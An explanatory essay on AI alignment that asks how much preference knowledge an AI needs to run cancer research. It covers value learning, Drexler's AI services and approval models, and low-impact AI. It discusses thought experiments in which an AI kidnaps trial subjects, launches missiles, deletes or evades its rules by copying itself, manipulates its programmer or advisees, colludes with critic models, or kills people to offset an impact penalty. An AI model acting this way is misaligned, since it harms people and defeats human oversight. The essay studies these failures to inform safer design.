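# How much an AI must know about human preferences to be trusted with curing cancer

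## What the AI has to be told, and what it has to find out

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want. One question in the field is how much an AI has to know about people before they can give it a task and stop supervising it. Curing cancer is a good example because almost everyone wants it done, nobody knows how to do it, and some ways of trying would be monstrous.

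AI companies also promise a cure for cancer. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told investors in November 2026 that cancer would be among the "relics of the past" in less than a decade, and that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible. The Independent reported a more hedged prediction that Sam Altman of OpenAI made in September 2025, that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI could maybe "figure out how to cure cancer". Altman's phrase "figure out" suggests that the AI is supposed to find the method itself, which matters more here than who is right about the date.

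AI systems already do parts of the work. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) describes a research tool called Claude Science. Its coordinating agent (a program that carries out many steps by itself) drafts plans, submits computing jobs and has specialised agents search for information. Anthropic has also started its own drug discovery programme, at first for rare and neglected diseases.

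### Three things people could supply

The most direct approach would be to give an AI the solution, including the molecule, dose and schedule, and have the AI carry it out. At the other extreme, people could give it a full value specification, which describes everything they care about completely enough for the AI to judge any outcome without further human input. A task specification falls between the two. It states the result people want and the trade-offs and means they accept, but not how to reach that result.

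Nobody can tell the AI how to cure cancer, because nobody knows. Most advanced cancers remain incurable, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance for companies, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*. Experts' guesses about what will work are also mostly wrong. *Historical Perspective and Current Trends in Anticancer Drug Development* gives the commonly cited figures that nine out of ten drug candidates fail in clinical trials or at registration, and that a new drug typically takes over 10 to 15 years and costs more than one to two billion dollars.

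Nobody could write down the recipe for some treatments in advance. DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese overview of AI in medicine, describes one such treatment, a cancer vaccine made separately for each patient and designed partly by machine learning. In August 2026, Moderna and Merck announced that the vaccine had met the main goal of a phase 3 trial in melanoma. Because each patient needs a different recipe, people could at most write down a procedure for producing recipes, and finding a procedure that works is the research.

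So people have to fall back on a task specification, which for cancer has three parts. The first is the goal of a cure and what counts as one, such as patients living long and well without the disease rather than having clean scans for six months. The second is which drawbacks they accept, such as nausea, nerve damage, expense or delay, and how much of each. The third is which means they forbid, such as putting people into a trial without their consent, however useful the data would be. Drawbacks have a trade-off rate, meaning that people will accept more of them for a large enough benefit, whereas forbidden means are supposed to stay forbidden even when the benefit grows. A bare request to cure cancer, like the one in Nate Soares's thought experiment, contains only the first part.

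The problem with a task specification is that the list of unacceptable harms has no obvious end. If an AI can affect anything people care about, the list may have to mention everything people care about, which would make the task specification a full value specification. Most of the disagreement here is about whether that happens.

### A programme against one cancer

Suppose an AI directs a research programme against one kind of cancer. It picks what to test, designs the trials, spends the budget and runs laboratories through human staff and robots. Here are eight decisions it would face.

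| Decision | What medical facts can tell the AI | What depends on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Which molecules to test | Nearly everything, given the goal | Very little |
| Dose against toxicity | How benefit and harm change with the dose | How much harm is worth how much benefit |
| Consent in trials | The risks a volunteer would run | That nobody takes part without agreeing, and what counts as agreeing |
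| Animal use | Whether another test would work as well | How much animal suffering counts if none would |
| Money taken from other patients | How much health the money would buy elsewhere | Whether total health is the thing to maximise |
| Rare forms of the cancer | How many people have them and what treatment costs | Whether to pay more per year of life for those people |
| Laboratory safety | The chance and size of an accident | What chance is tolerable for neighbours who never agreed to it |
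| When to stop a trial | The rate of deaths and severe reactions so far | The rate at which to stop |

Only the choice of molecules is almost purely a question of fact, though the questions in the other rows also depend heavily on facts.

Most drugs for cancer that has spread also harm healthy cells, and the doses patients can bear are often too low to eradicate the cancer, as *Screening for Selective Anticancer Activity of Extracts from 59 Plant Species* points out. An AI that aimed only to kill cancer cells would exceed those doses. Trial designers traditionally looked for the maximum tolerated dose by giving small groups of patients rising doses until a preset share had severe or life-threatening reactions. The FDA attributes this practice partly to the biology of chemotherapy and partly to preference, since patients and doctors would accept a great deal of toxicity when they had no effective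 alternative. Many newer drugs may work about as well at lower doses. Patients can be on them for years, and over that time even mild diarrhoea may make someone stop taking the drug if it never lets up. The FDA now wants companies to look for the dose with the best balance of benefit and risk, and *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* describes the same shift in how researchers think about early trials.

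The FDA's advice on stopping clinical trials is much like a short task specification. It tells companies to set rules for excessive toxicity before the trial starts, and to write down whether they will pause the trial, close a dosage group or end the trial if deaths or serious reactions run too high. The acceptable percentages vary with the drug, the disease and the stage of development. People can set these limits without knowing whether the drug works, which gives some hope that they can also set limits for an AI whose methods they can't foresee.

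Researchers have estimated how much health other patients lose when money for their care goes to new drugs instead. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which drugs the National Health Service should pay for, and it measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. *Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) adds up the effects of 183 drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. Patients who took them gained about 3.75 million QALYs. The drugs cost an extra £75.1 billion, which could have bought about 5 million QALYs through existing services, at roughly £15,000 each. By this estimate, other patients lost more health than the recipients gained.

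That result depends heavily on the £15,000 figure. At £20,000 per QALY, the gains and losses are equal. Which figure is right is a factual question that an AI might help to settle. But no fact settles whether total health is the right thing to maximise, and NICE does not act as if it is. It normally accepts £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, but in its programme for very rare diseases it accepts £100,000, rising to £300,000 if the expected gain is large enough. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* estimates that each QALY gained at those prices displaces between 6 and 60 elsewhere. An AI could find all of these numbers in public documents, but it would still have to work out whether the higher thresholds reflect something people in England value or a concession they would withdraw if they knew what it displaced.

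### Where the AI can learn what people want

Engineers often give an AI its goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action, and the AI tries to make that number large. What people want from a cancer drug is hard to measure directly, so engineers tend to choose a proxy objective, something measurable that stands in for the real aim but leaves part of it out. Tumour shrinkage is one such proxy, but a drug can shrink tumours and leave patients no better off. The maximum tolerated dose was another, and it worked reasonably well until new kinds of cancer drugs came into use.

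Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, suggested that an AI should treat a reward function that somebody wrote as evidence of what they wanted, and not as the goal itself. They put it alongside many other kinds of preference data, which is any evidence about what people want. Their idea is that every such piece of evidence is a choice. To interpret it, the AI needs to know which options the person had and what each option would have meant for the AI's behaviour. It then assumes that people pick better options more often, though not always:

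$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

Here $C$ is the set of options and $c$ is the one the person picked. The function $\psi$ turns an option into a course of events, the reward function $r$ scores that course of events by what the person wants, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks well. If $\beta$ is zero, choices are random and the AI learns nothing from them. If $\beta$ is very large, each choice shows that no other option was better. The AI starts with many candidate reward functions and uses Bayes's rule to shift its belief towards those that make the observed choices likely.

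In the cancer programme, an oncologist might compare two trial protocols. The AI can learn from her answer only about the ways they differ, so if both require consent, it learns nothing about consent. A demonstration, such as the full record of a trial she ran well, narrows down her preferences further, because she could have run the trial in countless other ways. If she lowers a dose that the AI proposed, the correction gives precise information about that dose but little about anything else. When an ethics board shuts down a trial, the AI can infer that continuing was worse than stopping, but not why.

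Written rules can cover cases that haven't come up yet, provided the AI reads them sensibly. An AI could obey "Do not harm patients" by never treating any. In the model of Jeon and colleagues, the AI rejects that reading because someone who wanted no treatment would have asked for that. The state in which people have left the world is also evidence of what they want. For example, trial offices keep files of signed consent forms, and the effort of collecting them suggests that people care about consent.

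A weakness of the method, which Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that the AI often has to guess which options people had. Cancer patients, for example, accepted very toxic chemotherapy because they had nothing better. An AI that saw them accept it, but didn't realize they had no better option, would conclude that cancer patients don't much mind toxicity.

It is less clear which kind of data is best. In small experiments, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations taught the most at first and comparisons did better later, for fine-tuning. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback on ten simulated control and driving tasks: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a whole class of situations) and preferences between two such classes. The last two generally did best. This is only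 weak evidence for written rules, because a computer generated all the feedback from a reward function that the researchers already had, and the "descriptions" were averages over clusters of similar situations, not sentences. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the 2020 framework to combining demonstrations, comparisons and switching off.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

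In his essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two extremes for how much an AI should try to learn about what people want. In ambitious value learning, the AI learns what people want over the very long term, well enough to carry on without them. It could go on pursuing its user's goals if the user died tomorrow, or rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted if humanity disappeared. Over months and years, it might pursue quite different subgoals from the ones its user would have picked, because it thinks they serve the user's real aims better.

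In narrow value learning, the AI learns the subgoals and limits people have in a particular activity. In Christiano's examples, the user wants an appointment for Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone, or wants to fix a particular bug without introducing new problems. The AI may correct the user's errors, but only those the user would recognise as errors.

Christiano thinks the ambitious kind is very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and he doubts that there is always a single thing they want. The AI would also have to extend those answers to population ethics (how to value bringing new people into existence), which creatures matter, and technologies nobody has thought of. He does not see how to do this even with unlimited computing power.

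Narrow value learning may be no use for anything really new. Christiano himself raises this objection, noting that a clever enough machine will make plans no human would have thought of, and that people will want to use them. He still thinks researchers underrate it, and gives three reasons.

- Many of the things people want as a means to other things are clear, such as staying in effective control of their AI systems, gaining resources and understanding the world better. An AI could pursue these with all its ingenuity and keep asking its users questions as circumstances change, without ever resolving the cases where their intuitions conflict.
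- An AI that can't infer people's distant goals might still learn enough to help them think, by catching mistakes they would want caught. One could then define a good outcome as one that people would judge good after long deliberation of this kind.
- People with capable assistants can make and carry out very sophisticated plans, so help with short-term goals may be all they need.

He expects narrow value learning would make even superintelligent systems much easier to control, but says nobody understands the relationship very well.

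Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, distinguishes ambitious from narrow value learning differently. In *What is ambitious value learning?* he defines the ambitious kind as learning an explicit utility function, a score for possible histories of the world, that captures what humans care about. An AI that maximised it could do better for people than they could do for themselves. Shah assumes unlimited data and computing power because he is asking whether anyone could define such a goal at all. For him, narrow value learning means producing the behaviour people want in some domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. The domain can be as small as somebody's taste in food or as large as their whole life, so narrow value learning gradually becomes ambitious as the domain grows.

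By Christiano's definition, the cancer programme seems to need only the narrow kind, because a cure is a subgoal and most of the limits are familiar from medicine. By Shah's, it is harder to say, since a new kind of treatment may fall outside the domain the AI learned from. For example, the maximum tolerated dose was a sensible subgoal for chemotherapy, but an AI that had learned it without the reasons behind it would have kept applying it to drugs for which it made little sense.

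### What it means to trust the AI

For this question, people can trust an AI if they can rely on it to act or ask first, as appropriate, without their checking every step. It doesn't always have to be right about what they want. The AI in charge of the cancer programme could adjust doses within an approved protocol and consult the ethics board before trying anything outside it. Asking can make up for much of what the AI doesn't know about people, but not all of it. If it asked about everything, it would need to know almost nothing about them, but they would be running the programme themselves. To ask only when it should, it has to know enough about people to notice when they might object. It also has to act on that knowledge, because a system can predict an objection correctly and go ahead anyway.

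## Thought experiments about a request that is too short

In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of very capable AI, gave the cancer example that later writers argue over. He imagined a superintelligent system whose task is to find a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. Nothing in that goal stops the system from stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people to experiment on. Soares says the clause about harm is hard enough to specify by itself, but it protects only the patient, not the other people and living things the system might harm.

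Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, has a more violent version. The AI in it judges a plan only by how much cancer remains, how fast the plan works and how likely it is to succeed. Launching the world's nuclear missiles beats medicine on all three, because killing everyone would end cancer completely, within the day and with near certainty.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, describes a version in which the AI does research. In the NZ Herald's account, the AI reads the literature, forms hypotheses and concludes that the quickest way to find a cure is to give everyone tumours and run trials on them.

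Alexander's AI pursues the wrong goal, since a cure should leave the patient alive. The systems that Soares and Russell imagine could find a good cure, but they use unacceptable means and harm other people.

A superintelligent AI could understand what its users meant and still pursue the goal they gave it. Soares and Alexander both make this point in response to the common objection that such a system would know better. They agree that it would know, but compare it to people who use condoms even though they understand that evolution gave them a sex drive for reproduction.

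### What the request leaves out

Soares quotes Russell's general explanation for why the results are so extreme. A system that optimises an objective depending on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. In linear programming, where the objective and all the limits are linear, it is a theorem that if there is a best solution, one lies at a corner of the permitted region. Soares extends this to goals in general because the cases seem intuitively similar. In the forum discussion of *The Value Learning Problem*, a commenter fairly objected that the general statement is much weaker than the theorem. The mechanism is still easy to see in a small example.

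Suppose a cure needs $W$ patient-years of trial data, and the AI can use $v$ volunteers and $u$ people it has conscripted. The research takes $W/(v+u)$ years. If $W$ is a million and there are 50,000 volunteers, the research takes 20 years without conscription. If the AI conscripts another 950,000 people, it takes one year. An AI that minimises only the time will conscript everyone it can reach, even without malice, because its objective has no penalty for increasing $u$.

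Now suppose its designers add a cost of $c$ years for each person it conscripts, so that it minimises

$$\frac{W}{v+u} + c\,u .$$

It conscripts nobody only if $c \geq W/v^2$. With 50,000 volunteers, this threshold is about three and a half hours of delay per person. With only 10,000, the threshold rises to more than three and a half days. A penalty high enough to prevent kidnapping can therefore become too low when volunteers are scarce, which is when kidnapping would be most useful. This is a reason to prohibit using people without their consent rather than just penalize it.

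The thought experiments leave out different kinds of information, and some are much easier to supply than others.

| What the AI does | What the request left out | Would one sentence supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Launches missiles | That a cure leaves the patient alive | Yes |
| Steals resources | That it may use only what the owners have agreed to provide | Nearly, since property law settles most cases |
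| Kidnaps test subjects | That nobody takes part in a trial without agreeing | Yes for competent adults, but not for children or unconscious patients |
| Gives everyone tumours | That researchers may not make people ill to learn faster | Mostly, though some trials infect healthy volunteers with their consent |
| Spreads laboratories over the biosphere | How much habitat a faster cure is worth | No, because this is a trade-off rate and it changes with the amount already lost |

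Kidnapping is among the easiest actions to forbid, although it sounds the worst of Soares's three examples. Laboratories are harder to restrict, because people want some of them and a complete ban would be wrong.

Even the easy cases depend on what the listener already knows. "Nobody takes part without agreeing" can be short because a human reader already knows a lot about what counts as agreeing, such as that a signature doesn't count if the patient was delirious or the doctor lied about the risks. The sentence would convey very little to an AI without that knowledge.

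### Adding prohibitions

Alexander imagines programmers supplying the missing information one rule at a time. They start with "Cure cancer – but make sure not to kill anybody". The AI could obey and do research, with a 50% chance of a cure within five years. It could also delete the rule from its program and launch the missiles, which scores better because it is certain to end cancer today. When the programmers forbid it to delete its rules, it builds a copy of itself without them, and the copy launches the missiles. When they forbid that too, the AI releases a deadly virus, reasoning that the virus does the killing.

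Under a stricter rule, the AI would have to cure cancer without causing any human to die. That rules out the virus, but it also rules out the cure. If a cure saves a million people, one of them will no doubt go on to murder someone who would have lived if the cure had never existed. Alexander admits that this sounds like a student's late-night philosophy, but a more ordinary example matters more. Early cancer trials give toxic drugs to very sick people, and some of them die of the drugs. The FDA expects this in its advice on stopping rules. The rule would prevent the first trial from starting.

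I doubt there is a rule of medium strictness, and strictness seems to be the wrong scale.

People accept a death from toxicity in a trial the patient chose to enter, but would not accept a single death from a virus that somebody released on purpose. A rule that separates the two cases has to mention consent, intention, the patient's alternatives and how likely the death was, and each of those terms needs explaining.

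Makers of self-driving cars have run into a mild form of the same problem. Quanta Magazine reports that very cautious cars drive too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, has often got stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind, because they were instructed to avoid moving objects.

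Soares gives a more general argument against patching. A prohibition blocks one route to a high score, and the system moves to the nearest unblocked route because it is still maximising the same thing. The programmers also cannot list every route. In a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. It used the printed tracks on a real circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The algorithm was extremely simple by today's standards, but it still exploited a feature its designers never considered.

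Replacing the rules with a better measure doesn't obviously help. In the discussion of *The Value Learning Problem*, one commenter proposed aiming the AI at life expectancy, adjusted for disability or quality of life. Another replied that a simple measure always leaves out something people would hate to lose, and that an AI could find many ways to make lives longer and worse. A quality adjustment that covered everything that makes a life good would itself be a full specification of human values.

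All of this assumes an AI that pursues one goal and treats every rule as an obstacle. Alexander therefore changes the goal by having the programmer tell the AI to cure cancer the way the programmer wants. For a sufficiently persuasive AI, it may be easier to change what the programmer wants than to cure cancer. No single sentence fixes this, because a ban on changing the programmer's mind would also rule out honest advice. Alexander then considers an AI that follows what the programmer wants now, before any tampering. His verdict is "maybe", because the idea could have an unnoticed flaw, would be hard to write as a program, and would give one person enormous power.

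The solution he likes best is an AI that understands and shares human morality, which is close to a full value specification. He points out that such an AI might refuse to work on cancer because it thought global warming was more urgent. People who want a cancer cure on request may therefore not want an AI that acts on everything they value.

Russell would keep the request but change how the AI interprets it. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he said that someone who asks for coffee would, on the whole, rather have coffee than not, but doesn't want the machine to kill anyone for it, empty their bank account or trek 300 miles across a desert. The machine should treat the request as a small part of a much larger set of preferences that it knows only partly. It then has a reason to ask permission before doing anything unusual, and to let people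 switch it off.

Russell doesn't expect anyone to build a complete set of human preferences into an AI, partly because people don't know their own. He has never eaten durian, which some people love and others find disgusting, and can't say which group he belongs to. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) makes the same point about medicine: a machine recommending a treatment starts without information about what the patient, family, doctors, insurers and taxpayers prefer in that case, and has to learn it as it goes.

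But an AI that asks questions needs some idea of which ones matter. Soares imagines a system that is learning from labelled examples what makes an outcome good. It spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether happy-looking figures need to have brains, its programmers have long since lost interest. A human would find it obvious that brains matter more than wind. Soares grants that a system with a good enough model of people might already have the data to work this out, but says it would be hard to design the system to use that data in the right way.

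### Drexler's reply

Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks the mistake comes earlier, when someone hands all of cancer research to a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) quotes Soares's example and answers it in a chapter whose title states his conclusion that automating biomedical research "does not require defining human welfare".

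Drexler's alternative is a large collection of AI services, each of which does a particular job. Biomedical research already consists of different jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, managing projects and allocating money. Developers normally limit a system's purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects. Software for self-driving cars, for example, drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. Drexler expects that systems for studying cancer biology will likewise perform experiments in particular laboratories, and that other systems will write up the results. None of them has the goal of ending cancer, so none has a reason to seize laboratories or people to end it sooner.

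People would still make the decisions that depend most on values. Drexler says investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical use need strong human oversight. Laws, regulators and institutional rules usually require it already, so he regards it as part of the task rather than an obstacle. AI could improve this oversight, for instance by describing how a research proposal would affect people, or by picking out the parts of a long plan that would worry an ethics board.

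Somebody still has to define each of these smaller jobs, but Drexler argues, using machine translation as an example, that the definition can be implicit. Google trained its translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and nobody gave it a formal definition of translation. The training data, the scoring method and the limits on computing resources defined the job instead. A good translator also needs very broad knowledge, including knowledge of human motives, yet it only turns one string of text into another. So an AI can know a great deal about the world and still do a narrow job.

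This is convincing for parts of cancer research that resemble translation, such as reading scans or predicting how a molecule will bind, where an AI can learn from many finished examples. It is less convincing for the programme as a whole, because nobody has millions of examples of cured cancers and a bad trial does more damage than a bad translation. Drexler himself says it is an open question how many tasks are like translation.

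To give an AI common sense about what is acceptable, he proposes approval models, which predict whether people would approve of an action or plan. Developers would train them on news, history, fiction, law, advice columns, court records, films and other material, most of which shows people acting and others reacting. Developers could also invite the public to "fool the AI" with difficult cases, then train the models on their mistakes. Today's language models, which have learned from much of the same text, are the closest existing systems to what he described.

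An approval model would reject the plans in most of the thought experiments. Kidnapping people, firing missiles, releasing a virus and inducing tumours are all steps that nearly everyone would condemn, and the model could identify them from the plan alone. Drexler distinguishes predicting whether people would approve of an event from predicting the event itself, so a model may fail to flag harm that nobody foresaw. It could reject a plan to poison volunteers and still pass a drug that damages the heart ten years later. More information about human values wouldn't prevent that mistake, because the missing knowledge is medical.

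He also has an answer to the problem of the AI that asks about wind patterns. Even a model that is poor at predicting approval should be better at predicting whether people would care about something at all. If the AI expects people to care but can't tell which way they would decide, it should ask. It doesn't need to ask about wind patterns if it expects that people wouldn't care about them. He suggests combining approval models with proposals for low-impact AI, since a model of what people care about helps identify which side effects are significant.

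Where people would disagree about the trade-off, Drexler wants AI advisers to offer several options with the expected costs, benefits and risks of each. The adviser drops any option that is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none, and people choose among the rest. Suppose one research plan should produce a drug in seven years for £4 billion and another in ten years for £2 billion. The adviser can discard a third plan that takes eleven years and costs £3 billion. It doesn't need to know how much a year's delay is worth, because the people who choose between the first two will decide that.

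An adviser might still try to steer the choice, and Drexler's remedy is to change what developers optimise it for. Let $p(m)$ be the probability that people accept a plan after reading message $m$, let $V$ be the value of the result if they do, and let $V_0$ be the value if they don't. An adviser that developers optimise for results will maximise

$$p(m)\,V + (1 - p(m))\,V_0 .$$

It can raise this by finding a better plan, but also by writing a more persuasive message, including a misleading one. If developers score it only on $V$, the result if people accept, $p(m)$ drops out and persuasion no longer improves its score. Drexler admits that commercial pressure may discourage this, because companies whose advisers flatter customers could attract more of them.

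The adviser still has to know which kinds of drawback people care about so that it can report them, though it can do without trade-off rates. If it leaves out animal suffering, the people choosing will not know that one plan involves far more of it. It can't report everything either, and the more kinds of drawback it counts, the fewer options it can discard. This proposal therefore shortens the task specification considerably, since the specification still has to list what people care about but not how much they care about each thing.

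### When one agent runs the whole programme

Drexler concedes that approval may be fairly easy to model for self-driving cars but "intractable for tasks that might have broad effects on human affairs". For those tasks, he says, the classic problems of aligning AI with human values return, although good models of what people find acceptable would reduce some of them. Broad tasks include deciding how much money to take from other patients, but not choosing which molecules to test. Drexler's scheme leaves the broad decisions to funders, regulators and legislatures, so no AI has to model them well.

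He also found it hard to imagine developers assigning all of cancer research to one generic system as a single task. That looks less far-fetched in 2026. General-purpose models now do many of the jobs he expected specialised systems to do, and in Anthropic's Claude Science, one agent already directs others. This is still closer to Drexler's picture than to Soares's, since the work remains divided and people run the trials. But a company could go further and give such an agent a budget and the authority to place orders and hire contractors.

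Russell never believed that narrow tools would stay narrow. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he pointed out that Yann LeCun developed convolutional neural networks, now a very general technique, for the narrow job of reading cheques. This shows that techniques spread, but it doesn't make a cheque reader dangerous, so it doesn't refute most of Drexler's argument. Russell's stronger objection is that, for many jobs, the only way to build an effective tool is to make it an agent, which perceives what is happening and chooses what to do next. Running a research programme seems to be such a job, because each result changes which experiment is worth doing.

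Drexler's limits on scope are much less effective when a single agent is in charge. A system that only proposes molecules can't kidnap anyone, whatever its goal. An agent that can hire, buy and sign contracts isn't limited in this way. Its owners can cap its budget and restrict it to certain laboratories, but they would then face the patching problem again, because they would have to guess which combinations of permitted actions are harmful.

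The law would still require human oversight, since a trial needs an ethics board's permission whoever designed it, but in practice there would probably be less of it. When separate systems and institutions share the work, each handover gives somebody a reason to check it. The designer of a drug needs a laboratory to test it, the laboratory needs money from a funder, and the trial needs a board's approval. A single agent would handle many of these steps itself, so people would see only the decisions it brought to them or was legally required to submit.

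The AI would then rely more on the approval model, and under harder conditions. Soares describes Bill Hibbard's earlier proposal to train a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then have an AI maximise it. The AI would do best by mass-producing cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser, and Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Drexler uses approval models mainly to supply defaults and limits, which is safer than making approval the goal. Even so, an agent that searches thousands of plans for the fastest one the model will approve is likely to find some that are approved only because the model is wrong. Drexler would have other AI systems criticise the plans, and argues that this could work even for superintelligent planners. It depends on the critics being about as capable as the planner and not colluding with it.

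Drexler has a good case that an AI doing one part of cancer research needs little information about human values, because people and institutions supply the rest. This case only partly applies to an agent that runs everything. That agent would need to know which of its decisions a funder, a patient or a neighbour would want to see, though not how they would decide. This is more than a list of prohibitions but much less than a full specification of human values.

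Soares's laboratories would be a hard test of that knowledge. An approval model that judged each laboratory separately might pass every one, because people generally approve of cancer laboratories, but the harm comes from all of them together. In Drexler's scheme, a funder or a planning authority might notice this, but an agent working alone would have to raise it with people who had already approved each laboratory.

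## Can an AI avoid harm without knowing what people value?

Approval models have to learn a lot about people. Some researchers have hoped for an approach that requires less learning. If an AI's job had a clear end, and the AI disturbed as little as possible while doing it, it might avoid most harms without knowing why anyone would mind them.

### A job that ends

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed much of this idea on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes one that takes orders from people one at a time, each of which it can finish with limited effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which works out for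 itself what would be good in the long run and pursues that without further orders.

"Cure cancer" isn't an order of this kind, because there is always another patient to treat. A bounded version might be to find a treatment that keeps 80% of patients with one kind of pancreatic cancer in remission for five years, on a fixed budget, and then stop. An AI with that order would have less reason to cover the biosphere with laboratories, but it would still have some. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) point out that an AI told to make only a thousand paperclips might use every resource it can get to be certain that it has made a thousand. Telling it to stop at 99.9% certainty doesn't help much, since the first plan it thinks of that meets the threshold could be an extreme one.

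Yudkowsky expects several advantages from bounded orders. The AI can question its users before and during the work. Its designers can limit its powers to what the job needs, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Most importantly here, people have less to describe. Explaining "cure cancer" to an AI so that it doesn't kill patients or cause other side effects would still be difficult, but might be simpler than describing everything of value. Yudkowsky's hopes were still modest. Arbital describes the change as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and warns that a machine that carries out any order will be a constant temptation to its users.

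The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has suggested that "do this one job without undesirable side effects" may be harder to define than an agent's utility function, because "undesirable" hides so much detail. An agent's utility function is a more natural concept, so it should have a fairly short mathematical definition. Yudkowsky answered that this would help if humans had a known utility function, but they don't. Someone would have to work out what people want in situations they have never faced, from data gathered while the AI was still weak and from people whom a stronger AI could fool.

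Kosoy and Yudkowsky are partly arguing about different things. "Whatever the patient would want after thinking it over" is a short definition, but finding out what that is would take nearly all the work. Kosoy may be right about the length of the definition, and Yudkowsky about how much work it takes to apply.

### Changing as little as possible

Even an AI with a bounded task needs a rule limiting the damage it does while carrying out that task. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) begin with an AI told to cure a particular person's cancer, which it could do by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Instead of adding prohibitions one by one, they propose having the AI keep its impact on the world low, whatever form it takes. Roughly, the AI's score is its success at the task minus a penalty for how much the world differs from how it would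 have been if nobody had switched the AI on. The main question in the experiments in simulated worlds is how to define that penalty.

One of their definitions would describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The measurements don't have to matter to anyone, but they must be varied enough that an AI couldn't take over the world's industry without disturbing some of them. Designers could therefore detect a disaster without having described it in advance.

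Arbital's *Low impact* adds that limiting an AI's impact would protect things the designers forgot to mention. An AI that didn't know people value forests would still have a reason not to build laboratories over them. Taylor and colleagues describe the aim as finding a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic". Most people would understand that instruction at once, but nobody has managed to write it down for a machine.

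An impact penalty depends on what counts as an impact. Everything anyone does eventually affects the weather, and through the weather nearly everything else. If the AI counts every change it causes, every plan gets the same huge penalty, so the penalty no longer influences which plan it picks. Testing might not reveal this fault. Arbital describes an AI that seems careful while its model of the world is crude, but loses all restraint once it learns enough physics to see that each of its actions affects everything.

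Armstrong and Levinstein reply that only predictable effects should count. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which leads the voter to choose the candidate who wins by one vote. The effect is huge, but nobody could have foreseen it, and many other small things could have swung the same election. An objection on Arbital is that this rule might let an AI release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

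The designers can answer the objection in the cancer programme, but only if some of their measurements count deaths. If a drug kills one patient in ten thousand, the AI can't predict which patients will die, but it can predict roughly how many, and a measurement of total deaths would include them. Choosing to count deaths tells the AI something about what matters, though much less than a theory of why death is bad would.

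In another of Armstrong and Levinstein's definitions, the AI considers a large collection of possible utility functions, chosen so that it probably includes whatever humans care about, and checks that switching the AI on would barely change the value of any of them. Nobody has to know which function is the right one, but a person or an AI has to know enough about people to be confident that the collection includes it.

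Requiring each AI to have a low impact can also fail to limit their combined impact. Suppose two AIs can do the same job, and each would do it if the other did nothing. Each can correctly calculate that its own work makes almost no difference, even though together they may transform the world. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but acknowledge that this patches one problem and doesn't show that there are no others. Combined impact would matter in a cancer programme where several thousand agents each ordered just one more laboratory.

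### What a cure is allowed to change

Curing cancer would itself change the world enormously. In an example from Arbital, 60 million people die each year, 10 million of them from cancer, and an AI finds a cure. Annual deaths should then fall to about 50 million, at least for a while. An AI that is penalised for changing the world would be penalised for this fall. It could avoid the penalty by killing 10 million people in some other way, which would keep the death rate where it would have been without the cure. This is worse than a loophole, because the penalty is designed to make the AI keep things as they would have been.

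Taylor and colleagues illustrate the same point with an AI that builds a house for somebody while keeping its impact low. The AI may do best by locking the owner out, since living there would affect the owner's career and the local economy. They say the problem is especially serious for large goals such as curing cancer.

The obvious fix is to hold the AI responsible for what it does while pursuing the cure but exempt everything the cure causes, which would excuse even a catastrophe. For example, a cure might consist of tiny machines that copy themselves, first in the patient and then everywhere else, until they consumed the biosphere.

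| Effect | If the AI pays for every change | If the AI doesn't pay for what the cure causes | What people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people die | Penalty | No penalty | The point of the work |
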